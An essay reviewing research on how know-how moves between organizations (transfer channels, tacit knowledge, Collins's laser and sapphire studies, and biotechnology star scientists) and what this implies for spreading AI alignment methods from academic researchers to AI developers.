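# Labor mobility, tacit knowledge and star scientists as channels of technology transfer, and what they predict for AI alignment methods

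## Ways know-how travels from researchers to users

Technology transfer is the movement of a technique, a device or know-how from the people who developed it to others who can use it. Someone at an organization that could use a method developed elsewhere might read the paper, download the code, phone an author or offer an author a job. Economists and sociologists of innovation have studied these routes for more than sixty years, mostly for transfers from universities to industry and between rival firms. Many of them have concluded that new know-how moves more with the people who hold it than through their publications.

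The same question arises for AI alignment methods, which are techniques for making an AI system behave as its developer intends, or for checking whether it does. A developer here is a company that trains large AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Many alignment researchers work at universities, nonprofits and small research groups. They cannot retrain a developer's largest models themselves, so their methods affect the systems the public uses only if a developer adopts them. These researchers could put their effort into clearer papers, usable code, joint projects or placing their students in jobs at developers, and the best choice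 depends partly on which of these routes works.

### The channels

Ponomariov and Boardman (2012), in *Organizational Behavior and Human Resources Management for Public to Private Knowledge Transfer*, reviewed the research on transfer from universities to industry and listed the ten most often mentioned channels. Bekkers and Bodas Freitas (2008), in *Analysing knowledge transfer channels between universities and industry*, divided the channels more finely, into 23, and found that Dutch researchers in industry and in universities hardly differed on how important each one was.

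The table below covers the main routes and includes Ponomariov and Boardman's ratings for the channels they rated. They drew these ratings from earlier surveys and simplified them to high, medium and low. "Personal involvement" is what they call relational intensity, the extent to which a channel depends on direct dealings between the people at either end.

| Channel | What it carries | Personal involvement | Importance to industry |
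|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and reports | Findings and procedures that the authors have written down, open to any reader | Low | High |
| Conferences | Recent results, and introductions to the people who produced them | Medium | High |
| Informal talk | Answers to the particular question a user has | Medium | High |
| Patents and licenses | A description of an invention and the legal right to use it | Low | Low |
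| Code and instruments | A working version of the method, which a user can run without rebuilding it | Not rated | Not rated |
| Consulting | A researcher's existing expertise, applied to one client's problem | High | High |
| Joint work | New results that both sides produce together, and what each learns by working beside the other | High | High |
| Hiring recent graduates | Their training, and often experience of a project the firm already cares about | Medium | Medium |
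| Moves and exchanges of established staff | The person's accumulated know-how and future labor | Medium | Low |
| New firms | An invention, often with its inventor, inside a company that exists to exploit it | Rated with patents | Rated with patents |

Ponomariov and Boardman conclude that industry most values the channels with the most personal involvement, but their own ratings fit this only loosely. They rate papers (high) above jointly run research centers (medium), even though the centers need a great deal of contact and papers almost none. In *Links and Impacts*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002) used a survey of industrial research managers in American manufacturing and found a similar mixture among the top-rated channels: published papers and reports, public conferences and meetings, informal exchange, and consulting.

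The low rating for moves of established staff is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that know-how travels with people. The category consists largely of university and industry scientists spending time in each other's workplaces, and explicit exchanges of that kind seem to be rare. Graduates, whom firms hire far more routinely, are rated in a separate row. The surveys concern universities, so they leave out firms that recruit from competitors. The order of the channels also varies across scientific fields and industries, according to OECD's *University-Industry Collaboration*, so the same ratings can't be assumed to hold for AI.

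The channels also overlap, so it can be hard to tell which one a method came through. A firm may find a promising paper and then hire its author as a consultant to help apply the result. Firms often hire graduates they already know from a joint project or a jointly supervised thesis.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge set down in text, formulas, code or machines so that others can use it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, sometimes because they cannot. A published laboratory protocol gives the temperature and timing, but usually not the technician's sense that a batch is going wrong. The standard example of tacit knowledge comes from a study of laboratories that tried to build a laser from published descriptions.

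Ponomariov and Boardman share the common view in this literature that all scientific and technical knowledge is tacit to some degree, so most channels for transferring it require some help from its creators. A reader stuck on a minor point in a paper may need one email, while a firm working on a complex and unsettled technology may need years of joint research. Studies of university licensing find that most licensed inventions need further work from the inventor, even though a patent is supposed to describe an invention well enough for others to use it for a fee.

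In *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Innovation Systems*, a critical survey of research on regional innovation, Breschi and Lissoni (2001) argue that people can leave a message tacit on purpose to keep outsiders from understanding it, so tacitness is not simply a fact about a field. They add that people who share the right background can exchange such messages over long distances, in writing or by phone. If they are right, a recipient needs to belong to the group that understands the message, which might come from working in the same organization or equally from having trained in the same field.

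### Why owners cannot hold information in

An older argument also points to the mobility of workers, but without mentioning tacit knowledge. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether a competitive market would put the right amount of resources into invention, which he treated as the production of information. Because information often costs very little to transmit, any one buyer can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing.

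Arrow argues that legal protection helps but can never make information fully secure property. Using information productively reveals at least part of it. He adds, in a sentence later writers on hiring often quote, "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information." Property rights are only a partial barrier, he continues, because it is very hard to define an item of information sharply and distinguish it from similar ones.

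Arrow makes this remark in a theoretical essay, offers no data for it, and does not rank mobility above other routes. He is writing about leakage, the loss of information that its owner would rather keep, and he assumes that information is easy to pass on once somebody has it. Writers on tacit knowledge assume nearly the opposite, that it is hard to pass on even when its owner is willing. Either assumption implies that know-how will follow people from job to job, which may be why authors cite the two together. But if Arrow's assumption holds, a willing author can also reach everyone else simply by publishing, which may not be enough if the know-how is tacit.

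### Spillovers and paid exchange

Economists call it a knowledge spillover when one party's research benefits another party that has not paid for it. For example, a firm receives a spillover if it gets a useful idea from reading a rival's patent, but if it pays a professor to explain the same idea, it has bought a service.

Breschi and Lissoni complain that researchers in the field they survey often blur this difference. These researchers typically find that firms near universities innovate more, and conclude that knowledge is leaking to those firms. But the firms may be commissioning research from the universities, or sponsoring it in return for early access to the results.

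A worker who changes jobs takes know-how along, and the old employer seems to get nothing in return. Moen (2005), in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?*, found that technical staff in research-intensive firms earn less early in their careers and more later. In effect, they accept lower pay at first in exchange for what they learn on the job, so the labor market already prices at least part of the apparent spillover. This matters for deciding whether to subsidize research. It matters less for how a method reaches its users, although transfer through hiring will favor employers who can afford the wages.

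### How researchers trace the flow

Know-how can't be observed directly as it moves, so the studies rely on traces, most often patent citations, which are references in one patent to an earlier patent or paper. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1992) did much to establish the method. The economist Paul Krugman had written that knowledge flows leave no paper trail. Jaffe and his colleagues replied that citations are a trail of sorts, because a patent that cites another in principle builds on what the earlier one describes.

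In practice, the link between patent citations and knowledge flows is looser. Citations legally serve to distinguish what is new in an invention from what people already knew. The patent examiner has the final say over which ones appear, so an inventor may never have heard of a patent that her own patent cites. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and note that their own bibliography contains works from which they may have gained little. Much research, especially basic research, also never leads to a patent.

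Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, tested how well patent citations measure the flow of knowledge from public research to firms. They compared the patents of 676 industrial research laboratories with a survey of the laboratories' managers about their use of public research. Citations agreed reasonably well with the managers' reports about knowledge from open channels such as scientific publications, but not about knowledge from consulting and cooperative research, possibly because that knowledge moves privately and little of it is codified. Researchers who rely on citations can therefore substantially underestimate how much public research contributes to firms' innovation.

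Patents list inventors' names and the firms that own the rights, so a researcher can see when an inventor starts patenting for a new employer. They don't reveal whether an inventor advises that firm part-time while keeping her old job. Patent data therefore make job changes much easier to study than other forms of contact that might transfer know-how.

A second tool, the difference-in-differences design, estimates the effect of an event by comparing the change in a group it affected with the change in a similar group it did not affect. Suppose a firm hires an inventor and then cites her old patents more often. The hire may be the reason, or the patents may have become more relevant to everyone. In an invented example, the firm's citations to her old patents rise from two a year to six, while its citations to comparable patents by inventors it did not hire rise from one to two. The estimated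 effect of the hire is four minus one, or three extra citations a year. This estimate depends on the assumption that citations to both groups of patents would have changed by the same amount without the hire.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, show why it is worth comparing a firm's citations before and after it hires someone. Firms in their data were citing their future recruits' patents more than comparable ones even before the recruits arrived. A study that looked only at the period after the move would have attributed that earlier interest to hiring. The comparison still leaves a problem, because a firm may recruit someone when it is about to enter her field, and it might then have used her ideas without hiring her. Singh and Agrawal claim only some progress on this problem, and say that settling it would take something close to random assignment of moves.

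### Three claims inside one slogan

"Know-how moves with people" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is of very different strength.

- (a) Publications alone are often not enough for others to use a new method.
- (b) Contact with the people who hold the know-how adds something that the publications lack.
- (c) The form of contact that matters is a change of employer. The holder has to join the organization that wants to use the method.

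Each claim goes further than the one before it. Suppose a laboratory fails to reproduce a technique from the published account. That is evidence for (a), although a better account might be all it needs. If the laboratory then succeeds after one of the inventors visits for a week, that is also evidence for (b). It is not evidence for (c), because the inventor didn't stay, and if anything it counts slightly against (c), because a week was enough.

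The university inventions that need their inventor's help after licensing are a real example of this. They support (a) and (b), and an inventor can give that help as a consultant without leaving the university. Even the biotechnology studies, which people often cite for (c), include scientists who collaborated with firms as well as scientists who joined them.

To test (c), a researcher has to compare people who moved to the firm with people who had similar know-how and worked closely with it but stayed in their existing jobs. Few data sets allow this. Consulting is hard to observe, as Roach and Cohen's results suggest, and many hires grow out of earlier collaboration, so a joint project may already have transferred much of the know-how later credited to the hire. A study that finds more know-how flowing after a hire than with no contact shows that some kind of contact helps, but not that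 employment itself caused the increase.

If (b) is true and (c) is false, a small research group that wants to spread a method can advise several developers at once and keep its staff. If (c) is true, the group has to give up a researcher to each developer it wants to reach.

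## Tacit knowledge and why a paper may not be enough

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, or while believing a completely wrong theory of balance. People can also recognize faces that they cannot describe. British police used to build likenesses of suspects by having witnesses pick out features from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips and chins, though the finished picture was still only one clue among others.

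Polanyi argues that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on the small acts that make it up without focusing on them. A batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses. People usually can't list these acts because they know them only through what each one contributes to the whole.

He does not claim that such knowledge must stay tacit forever. Film of a skilled worker can reveal some of the movements involved, which may help in training, but he points out that the worker had the skill before anybody made the film. To the objection that people teach skills all the time, he replies that teaching succeeds because the pupil works out for himself something the instructions leave out. Someone trying to copy a new technique from a paper is in much the same position, and how much the paper helps depends on how much it leaves him to work out.

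### The laser that would not lase

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied a case in which written accounts left out too much. The TEA laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. This was hard to achieve because the laser requires an electric discharge that spreads evenly, and in dense gas a discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. A Canadian defense laboratory avoided the problem in 1968 by using pulses of current too short for an arc to form. It announced the device in early 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

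In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser. He interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether it worked.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from the Canadian originators, the laboratories had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or longer stays. Builders often failed after one visit and went back or phoned again. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed too.

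Collins described one physical reason much later, in a Physics Today interview, *Q&A* (2021). The laser draws its pulse from a large, heavy capacitor. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wires are, so someone working from one naturally put the capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. That lead was too long, so its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because they had seen it done that way.

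The laboratories that supplied the know-how did not fully understand it either. A researcher at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that only previous experience let him see that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of their transformer, which people then thought unimportant. Sources also passed on false requirements. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group found the electrodes impossible to make, but another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail. The filed electrodes and the banister rail both worked. Collins thought the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

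Some of the failures had less to do with tacit knowledge than with papers that lacked detail. According to Collins, the early articles did little more than claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article never contains enough for someone else to repeat the work. (In the 2021 interview he was more positive, recalling very good information in the journals.) A complete article would be a fairer test, and one appeared before Collins published, with scale drawings, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group tried to follow it, but they first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and the call led them to change the electrode material. Their attempt therefore can't show whether the article was enough on its own. In a later summary that Commoncog quotes, however, Collins includes papers this detailed among those that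 weren't enough without contact.

Collins warns that a new, experimental field was probably unusually good for illustrating his argument. Evidence from a dozen laboratories can show that a paper is sometimes not enough, and why, but not how often this happens or whether the know-how behind an alignment method is tacit in the same way.

The twelve transfers Collins mapped also give little support to the claim that the holder of the know-how has to change employer. Four involved a longer stay (a visiting fellowship, a student placement or a period of work at the source laboratory). The other eight needed only visits and calls.

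### Twenty years of sapphire

The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly a vibration in it dies away; a bell with a high Q rings for a long time. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a dispute about the Q of sapphire. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a Q that high because they would add less noise. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million.

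The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and uses a laser to watch the ringing decay. The thread, its clamp and the remaining air all drain energy, so a mediocre setup gives a low reading however good the crystal is. A Western group with a low reading could not tell whether its own technique was poor, the Moscow crystals were special or the Moscow figures were wrong.

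In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Glasgow physicists were certain that the Russian results were real because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. They spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions on a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, and got a Q no higher than about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said, and they still believed him. In June 1999 he returned with another crystal, and after a week's work the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

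So contact both passed on technique and persuaded the Glasgow group to keep going through months of failure that would otherwise have looked like evidence against the claim. Such trust is useful only if the original result is right, because if the Moscow figures had been wrong, the Glasgow group would have wasted those months.

Much of the technique sounds trivial once written down. Checkhov pumped the chamber for half as long as the Glasgow group did, since a rough vacuum was good enough for trial runs. He used a much shorter thread, made of fine Chinese silk instead of their steel piano wire. The thread needed a little grease, so he used lard or ran it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some of the Glasgow physicists' skin grease worked better than others', and the laboratory notebook recorded whose was on which thread. Above all, the Glasgow group learned patience. They had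 been accepting a value once several runs agreed on it, while Checkhov kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

The Moscow group had published part of this. Their 1985 book in English mentions pork fat on the fiber and has a diagram with a very short suspension. Collins notes that a reader could easily take the diagram as merely schematic. The laser builders had made a similar mistake with their circuit diagram when they treated a length that mattered as one they could choose for convenience.

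Collins attributes at least some, but not all, of the twenty-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. Scientific ties between Russia and the West were also weak, and some Western physicists doubted the results. Personal contact was not the only way to replicate them. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had done so independently, using tungsten wire. The contact that worked for Glasgow consisted of three visits of about a week each, and nobody changed jobs.

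### What fails to pass between laboratories

Collins divides the knowledge that scientists pass on in person but not in print into five classes. The laser and sapphire studies include examples of four of them.

- *Concealed knowledge.* The holder keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it. Some laser builders answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not think to ask about.
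- *Mismatched salience.* A difficult experiment has endless variables, and the two sides pay attention to different ones. The Glasgow group chose the length of its threads to resemble those in a full-scale detector, and did not think of it as something that might spoil the measurement.
- *Ostensive knowledge.* The learner has to see it or feel it, because words and pictures won't convey it. One Glasgow physicist could tell by looking at the band of grease on a crystal that there was not quite enough.
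- *Unrecognized knowledge.* The holder does something the right way without realizing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit. The short lead on the laser spread like this.
- *Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge.* People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it, and others can learn this only by long immersion and unconscious imitation. Collins found none of it passing between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the general language of science.

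Collins later regrouped tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, in a book discussed on the blog Knowledge Problem (2010). Relational knowledge is what people could tell each other but don't, and somatic knowledge is in the body. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals can only borrow it. Polanyi's cyclist needs somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to ride in traffic. Collins regards only collective knowledge as a real mystery.

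If Collins is right, many of the obstacles to repeating work from a paper can be removed. As scientists come to understand a procedure, they notice details they had missed and can publish them. Somebody may also build the whole procedure into a ready-to-use device. Collins also suggests an easier remedy, that authors report how hard the work was. In his invented example, a paper states that the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. If the Glasgow group had read a sentence like that, they would have had some of the patience they learned from Checkhov.

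### Secret, unwritten or just expensive

Collins counts even knowledge that is merely kept secret as tacit. In a stricter sense, knowledge is tacit if a holder who was completely willing to help and had unlimited time to write would still leave out the crucial part, either because she does not know that it matters or because she can't put it into words. If her account would be enough, the knowledge was only secret or unwritten.

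Knowledge can also be expensive to move even when it can be fully put into words. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defines the stickiness of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular user can use. Tacitness is one cause. Others are the amount of information, a recipient who lacks the background to absorb it, and an owner who charges for access. He cites a study by David Teece of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on know-how, not counting equipment and blueprints, accounted for 2 to 59 percent of total project costs, and 19 percent on average.

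The table applies these distinctions to some cases that are easy to confuse.

| Case | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Laser builders who told visitors the truth but not all of it | Secret | They could have said more and chose not to |
| The rough vacuum that is good enough for trial runs | Unwritten | It is a simple number, but papers seldom report trial runs |
| The length of the laser's lead | Tacit at first, then codifiable | Builders who had it right did not know why it mattered; now one sentence covers it |
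| The right amount of grease on the thread | Tacit | Experimenters judge it by eye, and nobody has a vocabulary for it |
| Diagnosing a disease at the bedside | Tacit | Textbooks list the symptoms, but students learn to spot them only with practice |
| Every condition a new aircraft will meet in service | Sticky | Many items may be easy to state, but there are too many, and nobody knows in advance which will matter |

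Whether a missing detail is tacit or merely unwritten sometimes depends on what its holder knows. Von Hippel quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying a gravitational wave detector. Suppose the glue on its sensors turns out to be critical, and the technician always weighs the sensors down with a copy of a physics journal while it dries. If the paper omits this, a reader can't tell whether the builder forgot to mention it or didn't know it mattered. The detail is merely unwritten in the first case but tacit in the second, where the builder would leave it out however much he wanted to help.

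### The skeptical economists

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) complained that economists had stretched the word "tacit" so far that it "now obscures more than it clarifies." They argued that much of what people call tacit is knowledge that someone could write down but hasn't, because doing so isn't worthwhile.

Cowan and colleagues, whose scheme Bartholomaei (2005) explains clearly in *To Know is to Be*, divide knowledge into what people have articulated, what they could articulate but have not, and what nobody can articulate. They set the last group aside as not very interesting, since it leaves an economist no choice to analyze. They focus on the middle group and on the codebook, their term for the shared dictionary people need to write and read a codified message. A codebook may not exist yet, or the members of a group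 may know it so well that they never open it. In the second case, an outsider sees people working without written instructions and wrongly concludes that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues call such an unopened codebook "displaced", and suspect that it explains why many studies found tacit knowledge to be crucial.

Where no codebook exists, whether to create one depends on whether the benefits justify the effort and expense. The work includes developing concepts and vocabulary, settling disagreements over them, and keeping everything up to date. Kimble points out in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that upkeep is hardest in a new activity, where the terms have not settled.

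Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) reply in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* that the analysis fails to separate knowledge about the world from skill in doing things, and that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing something. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, also objects to dividing knowledge into tacit and codified in the first place. Kimble, following Polanyi, makes a similar point using the example of a pianist, who needs both the written score and a feel for the keyboard at the same time. If all written knowledge depends on unwritten understanding in this way, nobody can go through a firm's know-how and decide item by item what to write down.

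The sapphire case partly supports the skeptics. The Moscow group could have printed its pumping times and a warning about thread length with almost no effort. Even the grease might be measurable if somebody weighed it. The laser's wire lead fits their account less well. Nobody decided that writing "keep this wire short" wasn't worth the effort, because the people with short wires didn't know the length mattered. A skeptic can answer that finding out which details matter is part of the work of codification. That is fair, but the skeptic then concedes most of Collins's argument, because until someone has done that work, a newcomer still has to visit a laboratory where the laser works.

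### Why valuable knowledge may stay unwritten longest

*Commercializing Knowledge* (Zucker, Darby and Armstrong, 2001), a study of biotechnology, argues that the average discovery is never codified, and that valuable ones tend to take longer to codify the more they are worth. A new discovery starts out tacit, especially if it is far from what people already know, and it takes work to create the terms and formulas that would let others use it. Until somebody knows what the discovery is worth, too few people want that work done to justify the effort. If it turns out to be worth little, nobody bothers. If it is worth a lot, the few people who understand it gain more from making further discoveries than from explaining the last one. During this codification lag, before outsiders can learn the discovery from written or built materials, the discoverers have what Zucker and Darby call natural excludability,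 because outsiders can't use knowledge that is both scarce and tacit.

The argument rests on incentives, and the evidence offered for it is indirect. In GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences, 81 percent of new authors first appeared as coauthors of someone already in it. We would expect this if newcomers had to learn by working with an experienced scientist. But doctoral students commonly publish first with their supervisors, whether or not the technique is hard to write down.

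The reasoning also has a gap. As a discovery becomes more valuable, so does its discoverers' time, but everyone else also becomes more interested in good instructions, and other people can write them once they have learned the technique. Discoverers may also gain from writing instructions. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and conference appearances had stopped his development program for a full year, in which he estimated he had traveled 86,000 miles. His account supports the claim that spreading knowledge takes time away from creating it, but it also suggests that complete instructions might have saved him some of the trips.

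The lag for the TEA laser was fairly short. By the time Collins published, about four years after the laser was announced, a detailed construction article had appeared and two Canadian firms were manufacturing the device. One British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build one.

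## Star scientists and the first biotechnology firms

In 1973 two molecular biologists, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported a method for taking a gene from one organism and inserting it into another. A bacterium altered this way can produce a human protein such as insulin. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* recounts that Cohen and Boyer applied for patents at the urging of Stanford's director of technology licensing. In 1976 Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs with the method. By 1990 the United States had about 700 biotechnology firms.

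At first only a few scientists could splice genes well, and nearly all of them worked at universities. If know-how moves with the people who hold it, new biotechnology firms should have appeared near those scientists and done better with their help. Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby, of the University of California, Los Angeles, spent more than a decade testing this with colleagues. Their work is some of the best-known evidence that know-how moves with people, but most of the scientists they studied never left their universities.

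### Who counted as a star

In 1988, Zucker and the psychologist Marilynn Brewer began looking for the scientists behind most of the early discoveries. They searched GenBank and called scientists stars if, by 1990, they had reported more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or written at least 20 articles reporting such discoveries. *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* (Zucker and Darby, 1998) reports 327 stars worldwide. According to Hess and Rothaermel, in *Intellectual Human Capital and the Emergence of Biotechnology*, the stars made up 0.75 percent of the authors in GenBank but accounted for 17.3 percent of the articles.

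The count stops at 1990 because machines were about to make sequencing much easier, after which a high total would have meant less. The team collected the stars' articles by hand because it needed every author's address to see whether a star or a coauthor worked at a firm, and electronic indexes gave only the first author's. The head of the laboratory is usually listed last in these fields, as the stars were on 69 percent of their joint articles.

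The definition has two weaknesses. It favors scientists who worked on gene splicing over those in other parts of biotechnology, as Zucker and Darby acknowledge. It also relies on hindsight, because it uses totals up to 1990 to explain firms founded from 1976 onward. Suppose a good but unexceptional scientist began working with a firm in 1980, used its money to run a bigger laboratory, and passed the threshold in 1988. The data would show a star helping a firm, even though the firm's money had helped the scientist qualify as a star. This is plausible because Zucker and Darby find that stars published more, and attracted more citations, while they had ties to firms than before or after.

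### Why the discoverers could charge for what they knew

Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1994), in *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, argued that in the early years of gene splicing, a scientist had to learn it at the bench from somebody who could already do it, whereas economists often treat information as something anybody can use once it exists. The need for bench training gave the discoverers natural excludability. Unlike a patent, this kept out anyone who hadn't had the training, even someone who had paid for a license.

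At first, the few people trained in the technique could earn far more from it than their training had cost. By the end of the 1980s, graduate schools taught it routinely, and discovering a gene sequence was no longer enough for a doctoral dissertation at a major university. Zucker and Darby, in *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, estimate that the stars' knowledge was extraordinarily valuable for about 10 to 15 years after 1973.

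The main evidence that people learned the technique from each other is still the high share of newcomers to GenBank who first published with an established author. Zucker and colleagues also found that newcomers were 36 percent less likely to write only with other newcomers than established authors were to write only with each other. Both patterns may just reflect beginners joining existing laboratories.

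Some of the excludability was deliberate, because some of the know-how was secret as well as tacit. In the early years the stars tended to write with people from their own institutions, which slowed the spread of the technique to other scientists. Zucker and Darby report that the stars did this more often when a collaboration was likely to produce something valuable. The barrier could also disappear without anyone teaching the technique. Inventors who patented a line of living cells deposited a sample in an approved depository, because it was hard to write down exactly how to create the organism. When the patent expired, other people could get the cells without learning how to make them.

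### Where and when firms appeared

In their 1994 paper, which appeared in revised form in the *American Economic Review* in 1998, Zucker, Darby and Brewer studied why biotechnology firms started where and when they did. They divided the United States into 183 economic areas, each roughly a city and the places that depend on it, and traced 751 American firms that had entered biotechnology. Of these, 511 were new companies, 150 were units of existing ones, and 90 were hard to classify. For every area and year from 1976 to 1989, they compared the number of firms that started with the number of stars active there, meaning those who had published at least three of the articles in the previous three years.

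Areas where star scientists were active in 1976–1980 had more biotechnology firms in 1990, even after controlling for highly rated university departments, federally funded researchers, total employment and average earnings. Top departments and federal funding also predicted entry. Each additional star in an area had a smaller effect than the last. After 1985 the effect of stars on new entry virtually disappeared, as we would expect if firms no longer depended on a few people for the technique.

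When Zucker and colleagues accounted for where the scientists were, they found that areas with more venture capital firms had fewer biotechnology firms. Without the scientists in the calculations, each additional venture capital firm in an area was associated with about 1.4 percent more biotechnology firms, which fit the common view that biotechnology firms appeared where there were venture capitalists to fund them. The researchers had expected a positive relationship or none, and could offer only tentative explanations for the negative one. Areas with plenty of venture capital may have grown fewer but larger firms, or the statistics may have been unable to separate the effect of venture capitalists from that of the great universities they clustered around. The safest conclusion is that a shortage of local venture capitalists did not stop firms from starting near good scientists. Investors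 could fund firms in other cities, and the study wasn't designed to test what would have happened without a venture capital industry.

The results for the stars' coauthors fit the theory poorly. The data set contains 7,718 of these collaborators, and the active ones had presumably learned the technique at the bench, as the theory says people do. Yet their effect on entry varied between calculations and was sometimes negative. Zucker and colleagues suggest that training collaborators may have taken up time that stars could have spent starting firms. Another possibility is that firms needed the stars' talent more than their know-how. Zucker and colleagues leave open whether mastery of the technique was enough or whether firms needed "the interaction of 'genius' with know-how." The answer matters for the transfer of any technique, because know-how is the only one of the two that people can learn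 from a collaborator.

In *Star Scientists, Innovation and Regional and National Immigration*, Zucker and Darby (2007) followed 5,401 highly cited scientists in all fields from 1981 to 2004. They again found that firms entered a technology in the places where its star scientists lived, and that the stars mattered more than their "disembodied" discoveries.

All this shows that being near a star was useful, but not why. Firms might have picked up ideas at seminars, hired local graduates, or paid the stars for help, and some stars started firms themselves.

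### Two kinds of neighbor

Zucker, Darby and Jeff Armstrong separated some of these explanations in a study of 110 California firms, *Geographically Localized Knowledge* (1998). For each firm, they sorted the stars' articles into three groups.

- *Affiliated*: the star gives the firm as his or her own address.
- *Linked*: the star works elsewhere, usually at a university, but at least one coauthor works at the firm.
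- *Untied*: neither the star nor any coauthor works at the firm.

Firms with ties to star scientists added 366 jobs on average, compared with 82 at firms without ties, and had an average of 10.7 products in development, compared with 1.2. A few very successful companies probably raised these averages a lot, since the top tenth of American biotechnology firms had 64 percent of the human therapies and vaccines in development in 1991.

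The study first counted all the university stars near a firm together and found that firms with more star science nearby tended to have more products in development. Other researchers had taken this pattern as evidence that knowledge leaks out of universities. The study then separated the university stars who had published with the firm's scientists from those who had not. *Intellectual Capital and the Firm*, the working paper behind the study, reports that the linked stars had a strong positive effect on products in development, products on the market and employment, with virtually no sign of a positive effect from the rest.

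The first result could mislead. Suppose ten firms operate near a university star, but only the two that write papers with her grow. The other eight gain nothing from being near her. The average firm near her will still do better than the average firm in a city with no star, so her knowledge will seem to be spreading to nearby firms in general.

By one estimate, five articles coauthored by a university star and an average firm's scientists went with about five more products in development, 3.5 more on the market and 860 more employees. Zucker and Darby had earlier estimated that nine such articles went with about three more products in development, one more on the market and 1,550 more employees. Both estimates work out to about 172 more employees per article, but the later estimate per article is three times as high for products in development and about six times as high for products on the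 market. The direction of the effect on products is therefore better established than its size.

### Leak or sale

Zucker, Darby and Armstrong concluded that most of the apparent local spillover was a market transaction. They drew on the results for linked and untied stars and on Armstrong's telephone interviews with university stars, who usually had tight contracts with firms. The scientists typically received shares in the company and agreed not to work for others. Zucker and Darby say their interviews do not fit the idea that scientists gave breakthroughs away in seminars and "barroom gossip", because the stars knew very well what their discoveries were worth.

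This supports Breschi and Lissoni's complaint that researchers too readily treat nearness to a university as a sign that firms get knowledge for free. When firms near a star benefited, most were paying for her help or belonged to her.

The study is good evidence against local leakage of knowledge, but much weaker evidence about the value of publications. Comparing firms near a star with firms farther away can detect only benefits that depend on distance. If the stars' articles gave every firm in the world the same free benefit, the comparison would not detect it.

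Counting joint articles also misses some kinds of help. A star could sit on a firm's scientific advisory board for years without writing a paper with its staff, and her work would count as untied. If such advice helped firms a great deal, the untied stars should have shown some positive effect. They didn't, which is weak evidence that working together in the laboratory helped firms more than advice did.

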